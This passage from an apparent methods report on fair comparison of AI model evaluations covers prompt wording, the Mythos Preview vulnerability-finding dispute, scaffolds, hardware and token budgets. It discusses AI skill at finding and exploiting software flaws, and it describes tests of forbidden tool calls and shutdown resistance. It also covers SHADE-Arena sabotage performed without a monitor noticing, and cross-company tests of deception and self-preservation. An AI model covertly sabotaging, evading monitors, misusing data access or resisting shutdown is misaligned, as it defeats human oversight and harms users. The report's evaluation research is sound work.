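| B | 43% | 50% | 7 |
| C | 37% | 53% | 16 |
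| D | 41% | 49% | 8 |
| E | 39% | 51% | 12 |
| Average | 40% | 51% | 11 |

The successor leads with every wording, by 11 points on average. The five leads have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so the average has a standard error of about 1.6 points (3.6 divided by the square root of 5). This standard error reflects variation between wordings and runs, but not chance in the choice of questions. If the laboratory had tested the March model only with wording B and the successor only with wording D, it would have reported a lead of 6 points.

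If the March model is no longer available and its only score comes from wording A, the laboratory can still run the successor on all five wordings. The successor scores between 49% and 53%, which is 9 to 13 points above the March model's 40%. Wording is then unlikely to explain the difference, unless the March model was much more sensitive to it. Older models may well be more sensitive, so the laboratory should allow a wider margin than the successor's 4-point spread.

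Testing several paraphrases of a prompt makes the result less dependent on one published wording, which later models may have learned. People should check the paraphrases, because a language model that rewrites a prompt can add or drop information. Running each wording several times helps to separate the effect of wording from chance.

The average score across wordings is suitable for comparing models. In a safeguard evaluation, the worst result matters more, because an attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works. But the highest of five noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck, so evaluators should choose the most effective wording on one set of items and measure its success on another.

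### The dispute over Mythos Preview

A dispute in April 2026 shows how much background information can matter. Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The findings Anthropic showcased included an old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and a subtler one in OpenBSD. Other companies then tested whether cheaper or publicly available models could find the same two flaws.

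*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own setup. The model received a whole software project and a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability in it. It could run the program, use debugging tools and repeat its experiments. The researchers had the model rank the project's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, then told each copy of the model to focus on a different file, starting with the most promising. The model found the OpenBSD flaw over about a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total.

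In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security company AISLE, tested whether eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, could detect the FreeBSD flaw. Fort gave them only the function that contained the flaw and told them what the function does and where some of its input comes from. Each model answered once, without tools, and all eight detected the flaw.

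In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, another security company, varied how much code the models saw. It ran five models eight times each with a simple request to find the vulnerability, first on the whole file and then on the single function. Fort followed up the first test with *System Over Model*, which fed whole files to a simple three-stage scanner. A model writes a security briefing on the file, searches the file for flaws and then reviews its own findings. Fort tested six models on the FreeBSD file, three times each.

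| Tester | Code supplied | Other information | FreeBSD flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Whole project, with one file to focus on | None specific to the flaw | Yes, by Mythos Preview |
| Fort, scanner | The right file | Briefing by the model; prompts tuned to common kinds of flaw | 13 of 18 runs |
| Semgrep, whole file | The right file | None | 2 of 40 runs |
| Semgrep, one function | The right function | None | 34 of 40 runs |
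| Fort, one function | The right function | What it does and where input comes from | 8 of 8 models |

Semgrep's two rows are the cleanest comparison in the table, because the models and the request stayed the same. Narrowing the code from the whole file to the function raised successes from 2 to 34. In another 8 whole-file runs, a model mentioned the right function, but only after naming a different bug as its main finding. Most of Semgrep's models found the flaw in the isolated function without the background that Fort supplied, so for this flaw, selecting the function probably helped more than describing it.

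Semgrep nevertheless concludes that none of its models found the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints". This conclusion is harsher than its score tables support, unless showing a model the right function counts as such a hint. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were credited with finding the FreeBSD flaw in all eight function-level runs, though neither earned full marks, which required a further detail about the flaw. Semgrep also accuses AISLE of telling its models how the flaws work. This accusation fits the OpenBSD test, where Fort's prompt contained a pointed hint, better than the FreeBSD test.

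On the OpenBSD flaw, both companies got weaker results even at the function level. Of the eight models Fort tested, only one recovered the full explanation and another recovered part of it. In Semgrep's test, Opus 4.6 identified all three components of the flaw in one run out of eight, and GPT-5.4 in none. DeepSeek R1 identified all three in two runs, but in one of them it concluded that the code was safe. A test of the FreeBSD flaw alone would therefore make the cheaper models look closer to Mythos Preview than a test of both flaws would.

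Fort acknowledges that the isolated function and the hints make the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan, but argues that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the search in much the same way, as Anthropic's ranking of files does. Critics reply that narrowing the search is most of the work of finding a flaw, and that a tester who already knows where the flaw is has done that work for the model.

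They also point to false alarms. After a reader said that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired function, Fort ran each model three times on each version. The six models that completed all three runs on the repaired code wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of 18 runs. A model that nearly always answers "vulnerable" will detect nearly every real flaw, so the eight detections mean little without the test on repaired code. False alarms matter even more in a search of a whole project, because a scanner that wrongly flags 5% of 35,000 files produces 1,750 false reports.

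The scanner results address part of this criticism. Three models took part in both of Fort's tests. With the isolated function, they detected the flaw in 9 of 9 runs and correctly passed the repaired code in 5 of 9. With the whole file and the scanner, they detected the flaw in 6 of 9 runs and passed the repaired code in 8 of 9. The scanner setup was less sensitive but raised fewer false alarms. Because the code, prompts and review all changed at once, it is impossible to say which change was responsible.

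Fort also scanned about 35,000 FreeBSD kernel files, reviewed the 30 to 40 most promising of several hundred findings, and reported new bugs, one of which a maintainer confirmed. This is evidence that a cheap model in a suitable system can find real flaws without being told where they are. Fort does not report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw.

None of these tests shows how Mythos Preview compares with the other models, because AISLE and Semgrep neither ran it in their own setups nor gave the other models Anthropic's budget. A model with a 1% chance of finding a flaw in each run would have a 92% chance of missing it in eight runs, so Semgrep's whole-file failures do not show that the same models would still fail if given a thousand attempts.

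Carlini and colleagues report one comparison in which the models took the same test. In one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects, Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five severity levels, and Mythos Preview produced 595. This comparison is better evidence of an advance than the showcase flaws, but it comes from the model's developer and counts crashes rather than confirmed vulnerabilities.

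Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a vulnerability from building an exploit, a working means of attack. It concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget is unclear. AISLE later limited its claim to finding and fixing vulnerabilities. It says its own system matches Mythos at these tasks, but this claim is about the complete system and not the underlying models.

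### A grid of information levels

The dispute would have been easier to settle if each side had tested its models at several fixed levels of information. For software vulnerabilities, the levels could be:

| The model receives | Success shows that it can |
|---|---|
| The whole project | Find the flaw without help |
| The whole project and the general type of flaw | Find a flaw of a known type |
| The right file | Find the flaw within a file |
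| The right function | Recognise the flaw |
| The right function and a hint | Confirm a suspicion |
| A description of the flaw | Reproduce or exploit a known flaw |

Evaluators then compare models within a row. They can also compare across rows if the model with less help does better, as when an older model fails when shown the right function and a newer one succeeds when given the whole project. If both models succeed, the results don't show which is better. The argument from AISLE's first test to the capabilities of Mythos Preview has this problem.

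Even a comparison in the favourable direction assumes that extra information doesn't hurt performance, but irrelevant material sometimes does. The comparison also requires enough runs. *Antaeus*, a 2026 paper on finding vulnerabilities, reports that models given each function recovered a confirmed flaw in up to about 81% of repeated runs, while agents that had to search for themselves did so in under 60%. A single run is therefore less reliable when the model has to search.

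Many existing benchmarks sit at different levels of this grid. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) lists what each one gives the model. Some provide the function, others the affected files and lines, and others a description of the flaw. The paper's own test provides a whole project and a general type of weakness, and asks which files contain it. The best of 27 models scored 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 38.4% of the 500 tasks no model correctly located anything. A model that scores this low could still detect flaws in isolated functions almost perfectly, because this test requires it to find the code before it can judge it.

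*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests of exploit building at the other end of the range. ExploitBench gives the model the vulnerable software and the patch that repairs it. ExploitGym gives it a description of the flaw and a demonstration that the flaw exists. A high score on either test shows skill at exploiting a known flaw but is little evidence of skill at finding an unknown one.

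A grid also shows whether extra information helps all models equally. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested four models on real software whose flaws were not public when they scanned it. They used two base prompts and six kinds of added information about the code. They weighted each model's findings by severity and averaged two runs. This is how much the totals rose between a minimal prompt and a detailed prompt with a map of how the code's functions connect:

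| Model | Increase |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36% |
| Composer 2.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% |

As with scaffolds, evaluators can't apply a correction measured on one model to another, and the gap between models depends on the setup. If Gemma began with 100 points and GPT-5.5 with 200, these increases would take them to 186 and 204, and GPT-5.5's lead would shrink from 100 points to 18.

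The table combines two changes, the instructions and the map, so it can't show what the map alone contributes. The design also includes the detailed prompt without the map, which makes it possible to separate the two. Each model first filtered its own findings, so one that filtered too strictly could lose real flaws. Results also varied between runs. An average run found between 68% and 91% of the security flaws that the same model found across two runs. The 2% for GPT-5.5 is within this variation, and with only four models, the pattern of smaller gains for stronger models is suggestive at best.

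### Information in propensity evaluations

Extra information usually makes the same task easier in a capability evaluation, but in a propensity evaluation it can change which tendency the test measures. Suppose a model can open a confidential file. If nobody has mentioned the file, the test measures how careful the model is without instructions. If the prompt forbids opening it, the test measures obedience to a rule. If the prompt urges the model to gather everything it can, the test measures whether the model resists encouragement. If the prompt grants permission, opening the file may not be misconduct. Experiments on whether models resist shutdown raise the same problem.

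Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, varied both information and wording in one experiment. Six models acted as agents in settings such as finance and education, with tools that gave access to sensitive data. The researchers used three sets of instructions. The neutral one asked the model to use its tools to help the user. The cautious one added that it should check whether an action was authorised and not access sensitive personal data without explicit permission. The encouraging one told it to call tools proactively. A program then checked whether the model had attempted any forbidden tool call. These are the percentages of runs without one, in scenarios that invited misuse:

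| Model | Neutral | Cautious | Encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 |

GPT-5.2's safe rate is 35 points higher than DeepSeek's with the cautious instructions and 34 points lower with the encouraging ones. If one laboratory used only the cautious instructions and another only the encouraging ones, they could reach opposite conclusions about which model is safer. A laboratory that tested GPT-5.2 with the neutral instructions in March and the cautious ones in September would see the model's safe rate rise from 31% to 73% even if the model had not changed.

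The researchers also wrote each request in two ways, one naming the tool to use and the other describing only the goal. With the neutral instructions, the wording made a statistically significant difference for only one model, GPT-5.2, whose safe rate was 10 points lower on average when the request named the tool. Naming the tool increased GPT-5.2's forbidden calls by 21 to 29 points in three settings but reduced them by 19 points in another. A family of paraphrases should therefore cover each kind of scenario, because opposite effects can cancel out in the total.

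DeepSeek's high score with the encouraging instructions is misleading. A run without tool calls automatically counts as safe, and DeepSeek made none in 35.4% of the encouraging runs, compared with 7.3% of the neutral ones. Among runs with at least one tool call, its safe rate was 14% with the neutral instructions and 22% with the encouraging ones. Claude's lead has a similar explanation, since it made no tool calls in 74% of the neutral runs. When models did use tools with the neutral instructions, all six had safe rates between 11% and 24%. The overall safe rate measures how often a model avoids forbidden actions, which matters to the people deploying it, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can tell forbidden actions from permitted ones.

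For a propensity comparison, evaluators can build the grid from the facts that affect how an action should be interpreted: the model's role, its goal, the rules it knows and the permission it has. They then run both models in every cell with the same set of paraphrases and report each cell separately. If they need a single figure, they can weight the cells by how often each situation arises in actual use, applying the same weights to both models. If the older result covers only one cell, evaluators have to run the newer model in that cell, and the comparison supports a claim only about that situation.

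## Matching scaffolds, tools and inference budgets

In the invented case, the comparison could be unfair even if the laboratory used the same questions, prompt and judge for both models, because in September it also used a new scaffold and a larger budget. Such differences matter most when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools before it submits an answer.

### Where a scaffold can decide the result

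Suppose an agent has to break into a simulated server and retrieve a hidden string. The model itself only reads and writes text, and the scaffold handles the rest. At each stage the run can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's skill at hacking:

1. The scaffold assembles the context, meaning the text the model reads before each step: the task, the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. A model that can't see how many tokens it has left may pace itself badly. METR (2026) added a running count when it tested two commercial coding scaffolds.
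2. The model asks to use a tool, such as a command line or a web search. If the scaffold lacks a tool that the task needs, the model has to find a way around it or fail.
3. The scaffold parses the model's reply to find the request. If the model writes the request in a format that the scaffold doesn't recognise, the command never runs.
4. When a command or connection times out, the scaffold may try again, report the error to the model or end the run.
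5. When the record outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, the scaffold deletes the oldest part or replaces it with a summary. Evaluators call the summary method compaction. If the summary omits a password that the model found early on, the model has to find it again.
6. The scaffold stops the run when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on tokens, turns or time. Some scaffolds accept the first answer, while others let the model check it and try again.

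*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that a better model makes fewer errors, but that what happens after an error depends on the scaffold and does not improve with the model. The second claim is too strong, because a capable model can read an error message and try another approach. Newer models also solve the same tasks more reliably than older ones with the same scaffold.

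### How much one model's score can change

The 9.5 points that separate Claude Opus 4.5's two scores on SWE-bench Pro, 45.9% and 55.4%, are about twice the range between competing models. In the standardized scaffold, the six leading models all scored between 41.0% and 45.9%. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* collects several larger gaps from other software engineering tests:

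| Model | Benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | SWE-bench Verified | 58.6% (SWE-agent) | 72–75% (its developer's scaffold) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% (general-purpose scaffold) | 68% (SWE-agent) |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% (general-purpose scaffold) | 46% (SWE-agent) |

Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes scores on the full SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-5's gap is three times as large on the Mini version, where one of the scaffolds was not built for software work. The gap depends on how poor the worse scaffold is, so a large gap doesn't show that scores from two reasonable scaffolds would differ as much.

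Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, varied the model and the scaffold together. GAIA is a set of questions for general assistants that call for web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times each in three scaffolds. One was ReAct, the simple loop of reasoning and tool use. Another split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. In the last, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out. These are the gaps between each model's best and worst scaffold on the harder questions:

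| Model | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 |

A software fault spoiled about a fifth of Opus's runs in the two planning scaffolds, and the table counts those runs as failures. If Starace leaves them out, Opus's gap doubles from 14 to 28 points and Sonnet's rises to 22. Opus's 14-point gap is right only if every spoiled run would have failed anyway. For 28 to be right, the spoiled runs would have to have succeeded as often as the others. GPT-5.5's 6-point gap is weak evidence of any effect, because the best and worst of three scores would differ by chance alone.

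Starace predicted before collecting data that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. On the harder questions, the scaffold with a planner, actor and rater beat ReAct for the Anthropic models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini, so a team that ran only ReAct would have understated Opus's performance more than GPT-5.5's. Some of the effect may come from tools, because the ReAct scaffold had a web browser while the other two had a search tool and a text editor.

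*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports much smaller effects. With the same model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, and most of these differences could be due to chance. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40, so two scaffolds that score about the same with a large token budget could score very differently with a small one.

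METR checked whether its own general scaffolds put models at a disadvantage. It compared Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In Triframe, copies of the model give advice, propose several actions and rate them before the scaffold carries out the best. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference in time horizon was statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise, so METR could have missed a moderate difference.

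Transcripts suggest that the commercial products did no better because they are mostly used by people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes ended by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and still submitted it.

Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by 9.5 points compared with one scaffold, but made no measurable difference on METR's tasks compared with a different scaffold. Evaluators who want to correct an old score for a change of scaffold therefore have to measure the effect on their own tasks.

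### Hardware and interfaces

The memory and processing power of the computer an agent works on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same scaffold under six settings, ranging from a limit of exactly the recommended amount to no limit.

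With the strictest limit, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, often because the system shut down the agent's environment after a brief rise in memory use. Tripling the limit cut these errors to 2.1% but didn't change the score significantly, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by another 1.6 points but added almost 4 points to the score, because the agent could now install large packages and run tests that need a lot of memory. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

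More memory helps some AI models more than others. In a task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a standard set of data science packages, which uses up a small memory allowance before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A tight limit could therefore give the second kind a higher score on a task that both can do.

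The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit, chosen so that any difference between scores at the two levels is within chance variation. It also advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the hardware matched. That threshold comes mainly from tests of Claude models on one benchmark, and extreme differences in hardware can change scores by more than 3 points, as the 6-point range shows.

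The interface through which the scaffold reaches the model can also affect scores. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface, and the developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 points on tau-bench, another agent test, between its own interface and a widely used standard one. Using the standard interface for every model may therefore put some of them at a disadvantage.

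### The effect of a larger budget

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. A broader AISI study released in June, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested three generations of models from two companies: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six used the same ReAct-style scaffold on five benchmarks. The study also included earlier results from two cybersecurity tests, one covering ten models and the other five.

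The token limits were set far above the usual defaults, and the context was compacted whenever it passed 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but the run ended if it kept giving essentially the same one. Each model attempted each task in the five main benchmarks five times with oracle feedback and five times without it. With feedback, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, was given a partial score. Without feedback, it was told only that its answer had been saved.

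The table shows how much the average score rose between the top of the usual budget range and the study's limit. The researchers did not calculate this gain for the cybersecurity tests.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit (tokens) | Gain in points | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1 or 2 of 6, depending on feedback |
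| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |
| AISI's 71 short hacking tasks | – | 50 million | – | All 10 |
| The Last Ones (attack on a simulated network) | – | 100 million | – | 3 of 5 |

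The two largest gains varied widely between models, and FrontierMath's rests on only 12 problems. The last column also needs care. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if its score is rising by at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens:

rate = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

On a log scale, a doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold increase, so a rise of 0.3 points over the last doubling is enough to count as "still improving". A model with 355 runs on the short hacking tasks would meet this standard with two more successes during that doubling. "Still improving" therefore means that the study did not find the model's maximum, but the remaining improvement may be small.

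The starting budget matters as much as the limit, because two teams that start from different budgets could describe the same curve as steep or nearly flat. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The paper's gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points start from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, when models have already solved most of what they will solve.

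### Repeated answers and separate attempts

Part of the improvement comes from letting models answer more than once. Between the first and last submissions, success rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, the smallest gain, and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, the largest. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. It also helped on SWE-Bench Pro (16.0 points with feedback, 12.7 without), but had no significant effect on the other three benchmarks.

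A run counts as a success if any of its submissions is correct, even when the model couldn't know which one was. McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback. This lowered success rates on most benchmarks, especially HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Crediting the best submission suits a task such as hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack worked, but is less suitable for medical advice, since a patient can't tell which of several answers is right.

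The researchers also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, counting the ten as a success if any one of them succeeded. Splitting the budget raised average success from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other benchmarks. Newer models generally gained less from the split, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with a single long run. Two evaluations can therefore use the same number of tokens and still favour different models, so evaluators have to match both the total budget and how it is divided into runs.

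### Runs that end too early

A model can fail a run because it could not do the task or because it ran out of tokens. The second is more likely for long tasks. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to the human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one, though individual tasks varied a good deal. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the ones that separate the strongest models.

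The Last Ones, for example, is a test that AISI expects to take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped at 10 million, every model would have failed, including any that could finish with more tokens.

Evaluators can look at how runs ended to see which explanation fits. In the TerminalBench runs without feedback, 34.5% ran out of tokens, and the rest ended because the model kept repeating an answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 7.9% ran out of tokens. A model that keeps repeating itself would probably gain little from a larger budget in the same scaffold. Evaluators can also test directly whether a larger budget helps. METR worried that 8 million tokens might be too few for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so it repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the estimated time horizon barely changed.

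Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens because they can use them on harder tasks, whereas an older model may get stuck early and gain nothing from a longer run. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed and solved them more consistently on five, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Most of the advantage at large budgets therefore comes from solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, rather than from using fewer tokens per solved task. However, AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

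The inference budget can also change how fast AI seems to be progressing. UK AISI estimates time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. For the best current models, the estimate is about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. UK AISI says the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since its longest task takes 12 hours. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

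ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI has kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens in its regular series so that results remain comparable. A fixed limit prevents the effect of a budget change from being mistaken for progress. But as models improve, the same limit leaves more of the newest models' capability unmeasured, so the series understates their lead over older ones.

### When the ranking changes with the budget

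These invented scores show how a fixed budget can put the wrong model ahead. Model A starts on a likely solution at once, and model B first spends tokens exploring the problem:

| Budget (tokens) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 38% | 30% |
| 5 million | 44% | 44% |
| 20 million | 47% | 56% |
| 50 million | 48% | 63% |

A team that tested only at 1 million tokens would report that A leads by 8 points, and a team that tested only at 50 million would report that B leads by 15. Each would be right for the budget it tested. But if one team tested A at 50 million tokens and another tested B at 1 million, a reader comparing their reports would conclude that A leads by 18 points, which isn't true at any shared budget.

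In AISI's data, newer models usually start solving tasks at smaller budgets and reach higher scores at large ones. Increasing the budget is therefore more likely to widen a newer model's lead over its predecessor than to reverse their ranking.

Published results do not always cover the same range of token budgets, even within one report. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* plots several models' progress through the 32 steps of The Last Ones. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16, each over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, so readers can compare them directly. AISI ran the older Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o only up to 10 million tokens, so readers can compare them with Mythos Preview at 10 million tokens but not at 100 million.

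### Fixed or tailored setups

Evaluators disagree about whether to give every model the same setup or fit the setup to each model. Using the same setup can cause a difference between scores only if it suits one model better than another. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and a leading product such as Claude Code for measuring what the best systems can do. It warns that customizing the scaffold for each model risks tuning the scaffold to the test.

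OpenAI replies that a standard scaffold can leave out something a model needs. Its example is compaction, which improves GPT-5.5's performance on OpenAI's simulated networks. A comparison without compaction would understate what GPT-5.5 can do and favour a model that depends on it less.

This is a good argument against a fixed scaffold that lacks compaction, but evaluators can give every model compaction, as McFadyen and colleagues did. A harder problem is that different models may work best in different scaffolds. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. If so, using either scaffold for both models would favour one of them. McFadyen and colleagues likewise note that comparability in their own study does not guarantee full elicitation, because a flat curve can reflect either a limit of the model or a setup that suits it badly.

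METR's usual practice lies between the two approaches. According to METR, it first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks, where it picks a scaffold such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code or Codex and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the model on a larger, separate set of tasks and checks afterwards whether the token budget was sufficient. Because the two sets are separate, any lucky results a scaffold had in development don't raise the final score.

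OpenAI cites METR's time horizons as an example of an appropriately fixed setup, since the tasks, scoring and small set of scaffolds stay the same within each batch of estimates. METR (2026) attributes a relatively small share of the change in its estimates to the new evaluation software it adopted along with its larger task suite. But two METR estimates can come from different scaffolds, because METR tests each model in the setup it judged best for that model, and it based that judgement on a small set of tasks.

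Tailored setups have a further weakness when the evaluator also develops one of the models. A company knows how its own model behaves and will usually elicit more from it than from a competitor's, even if it tries to be fair. Its model could then lead because of the company's expertise. In safeguard evaluations, the attackers' effort and resources also have to match.

### Testing the compromises

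One compromise is to run every model in the same several scaffolds, chosen in advance. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes testing a full grid of models and scaffolds and counting how often two models swap places in the ranking. A lead that holds in every scaffold is much stronger evidence than a lead in one. If the order changes, evaluators can report which scaffold favours which model.

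The grid requires many runs. Starace planned 6,255, covering three scaffolds, five models and 139 questions with three attempts each. The grid can also favor one company's models if all the scaffolds happen to suit them. Including one scaffold recommended by each developer reduces this risk. OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex as a shared scaffold for coding agents. That choice would be more neutral if evaluators also ran Claude Code or a general scaffold.

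McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a large shared range, so that readers can see the whole curve, including reversals like the one between models A and B. This works best when the evaluator records the tokens used at each success. A single long run then shows what would have happened at every smaller limit, provided the model did not pace itself to the limit it was told.

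Evaluations with the same token budget can still differ in cost, because prices differ and models divide text into tokens differently. For that reason, OpenAI suggests also reporting the expected cost per success where evaluators can repeat attempts. Suppose one agent succeeds in 5% of attempts, at $100 per attempt, and another succeeds in 50%, at $1,500 per attempt. If attempts are independent, the first needs 20 attempts on average, or $2,000 per success, and the second needs two, or $3,000. The second agent is far more reliable, but an attacker who can keep trying might prefer the first.

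Evaluators can also match elicitation effort, for example by giving each model the same number of engineer-hours and tuning runs on the same development tasks. Starace notes that for its original time horizon paper, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did lighter elicitation for the rest. Equal hours don't guarantee equally good elicitation, since engineers may know one model better or receive advice from only one developer. A more useful check is to record the score after each round of tuning. If one model has stopped improving and the other is still gaining 5 points a round, the second needs more tuning, regardless of how many hours evaluators have already spent on it.

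For most comparisons between models, the best of these options is to test each model with the same two or three scaffolds over a shared range of budgets. Other teams can repeat the tests, and comparing results across scaffolds reveals a weakness in any one of them. Matched effort is harder for outsiders to verify, but it is still needed to assess how dangerous each model could be when used by skilled people, because no fixed scaffold is likely to draw out every model's full capabilities.

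### The 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Both companies tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and each relaxed some of the safety filters around its own models for the tests. Both warned against precise comparisons, and their reasons show how a scaffold can affect tests of behaviour.

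In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) ran most of Anthropic's tests in a text-only scaffold that Anthropic had built and optimized for Claude. Models had to write tool requests in the conversation with special tags instead of using OpenAI's own tool system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts. Most often, a model wrote that it was using a tool and then ended its turn without using it. A careless judge could mistake this for deception. Bowman and colleagues think the errors complicate the results on deception and self-preservation but do not substantially change those on sycophancy and misuse.

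The scaffold also discarded the models' private reasoning between turns, which could especially hurt o3 and o4-mini. This mattered in SHADE-Arena, where a model tries to complete a harmful side task alongside a harmless main task without a monitor noticing. The Claude models succeeded at sabotage much more often, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the handicap. They therefore also compared the ratio of each model's success on the side task to its success on the main task. A model that completes 60% of main tasks and 12% of side tasks has the same ratio, one to five, as a model that completes 30% and 6%. The ratio removes the scaffold's effect only if the scaffold lowers success on both kinds of task by the same proportion.

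OpenAI (2025) had similar problems when it compared its models with Claude. Human testers had developed some of the conversations by probing particular OpenAI models for weaknesses, and OpenAI replayed the same messages to Claude. Reusing them may make OpenAI's models look worse, since the attacks were aimed at those models, and can miss weaknesses that only Claude has. OpenAI's models also accept a separate message from the software developer, called a developer message, which Claude's don't. Adding one raised o3's score above 0.98 and GPT-4.1's above 0.75 in a test of whether a mathematics tutor could resist giving away answers. OpenAI left it out of the main comparison to treat the models alike, so the comparison understates how well OpenAI's models resist in a product that includes a developer message.

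In one jailbreak test, most of Claude's apparent disadvantage compared with o3 and o4-mini came from errors by the automatic judge, which often marked polite redirections as compliance. Matching the scaffolds would not have corrected these errors.

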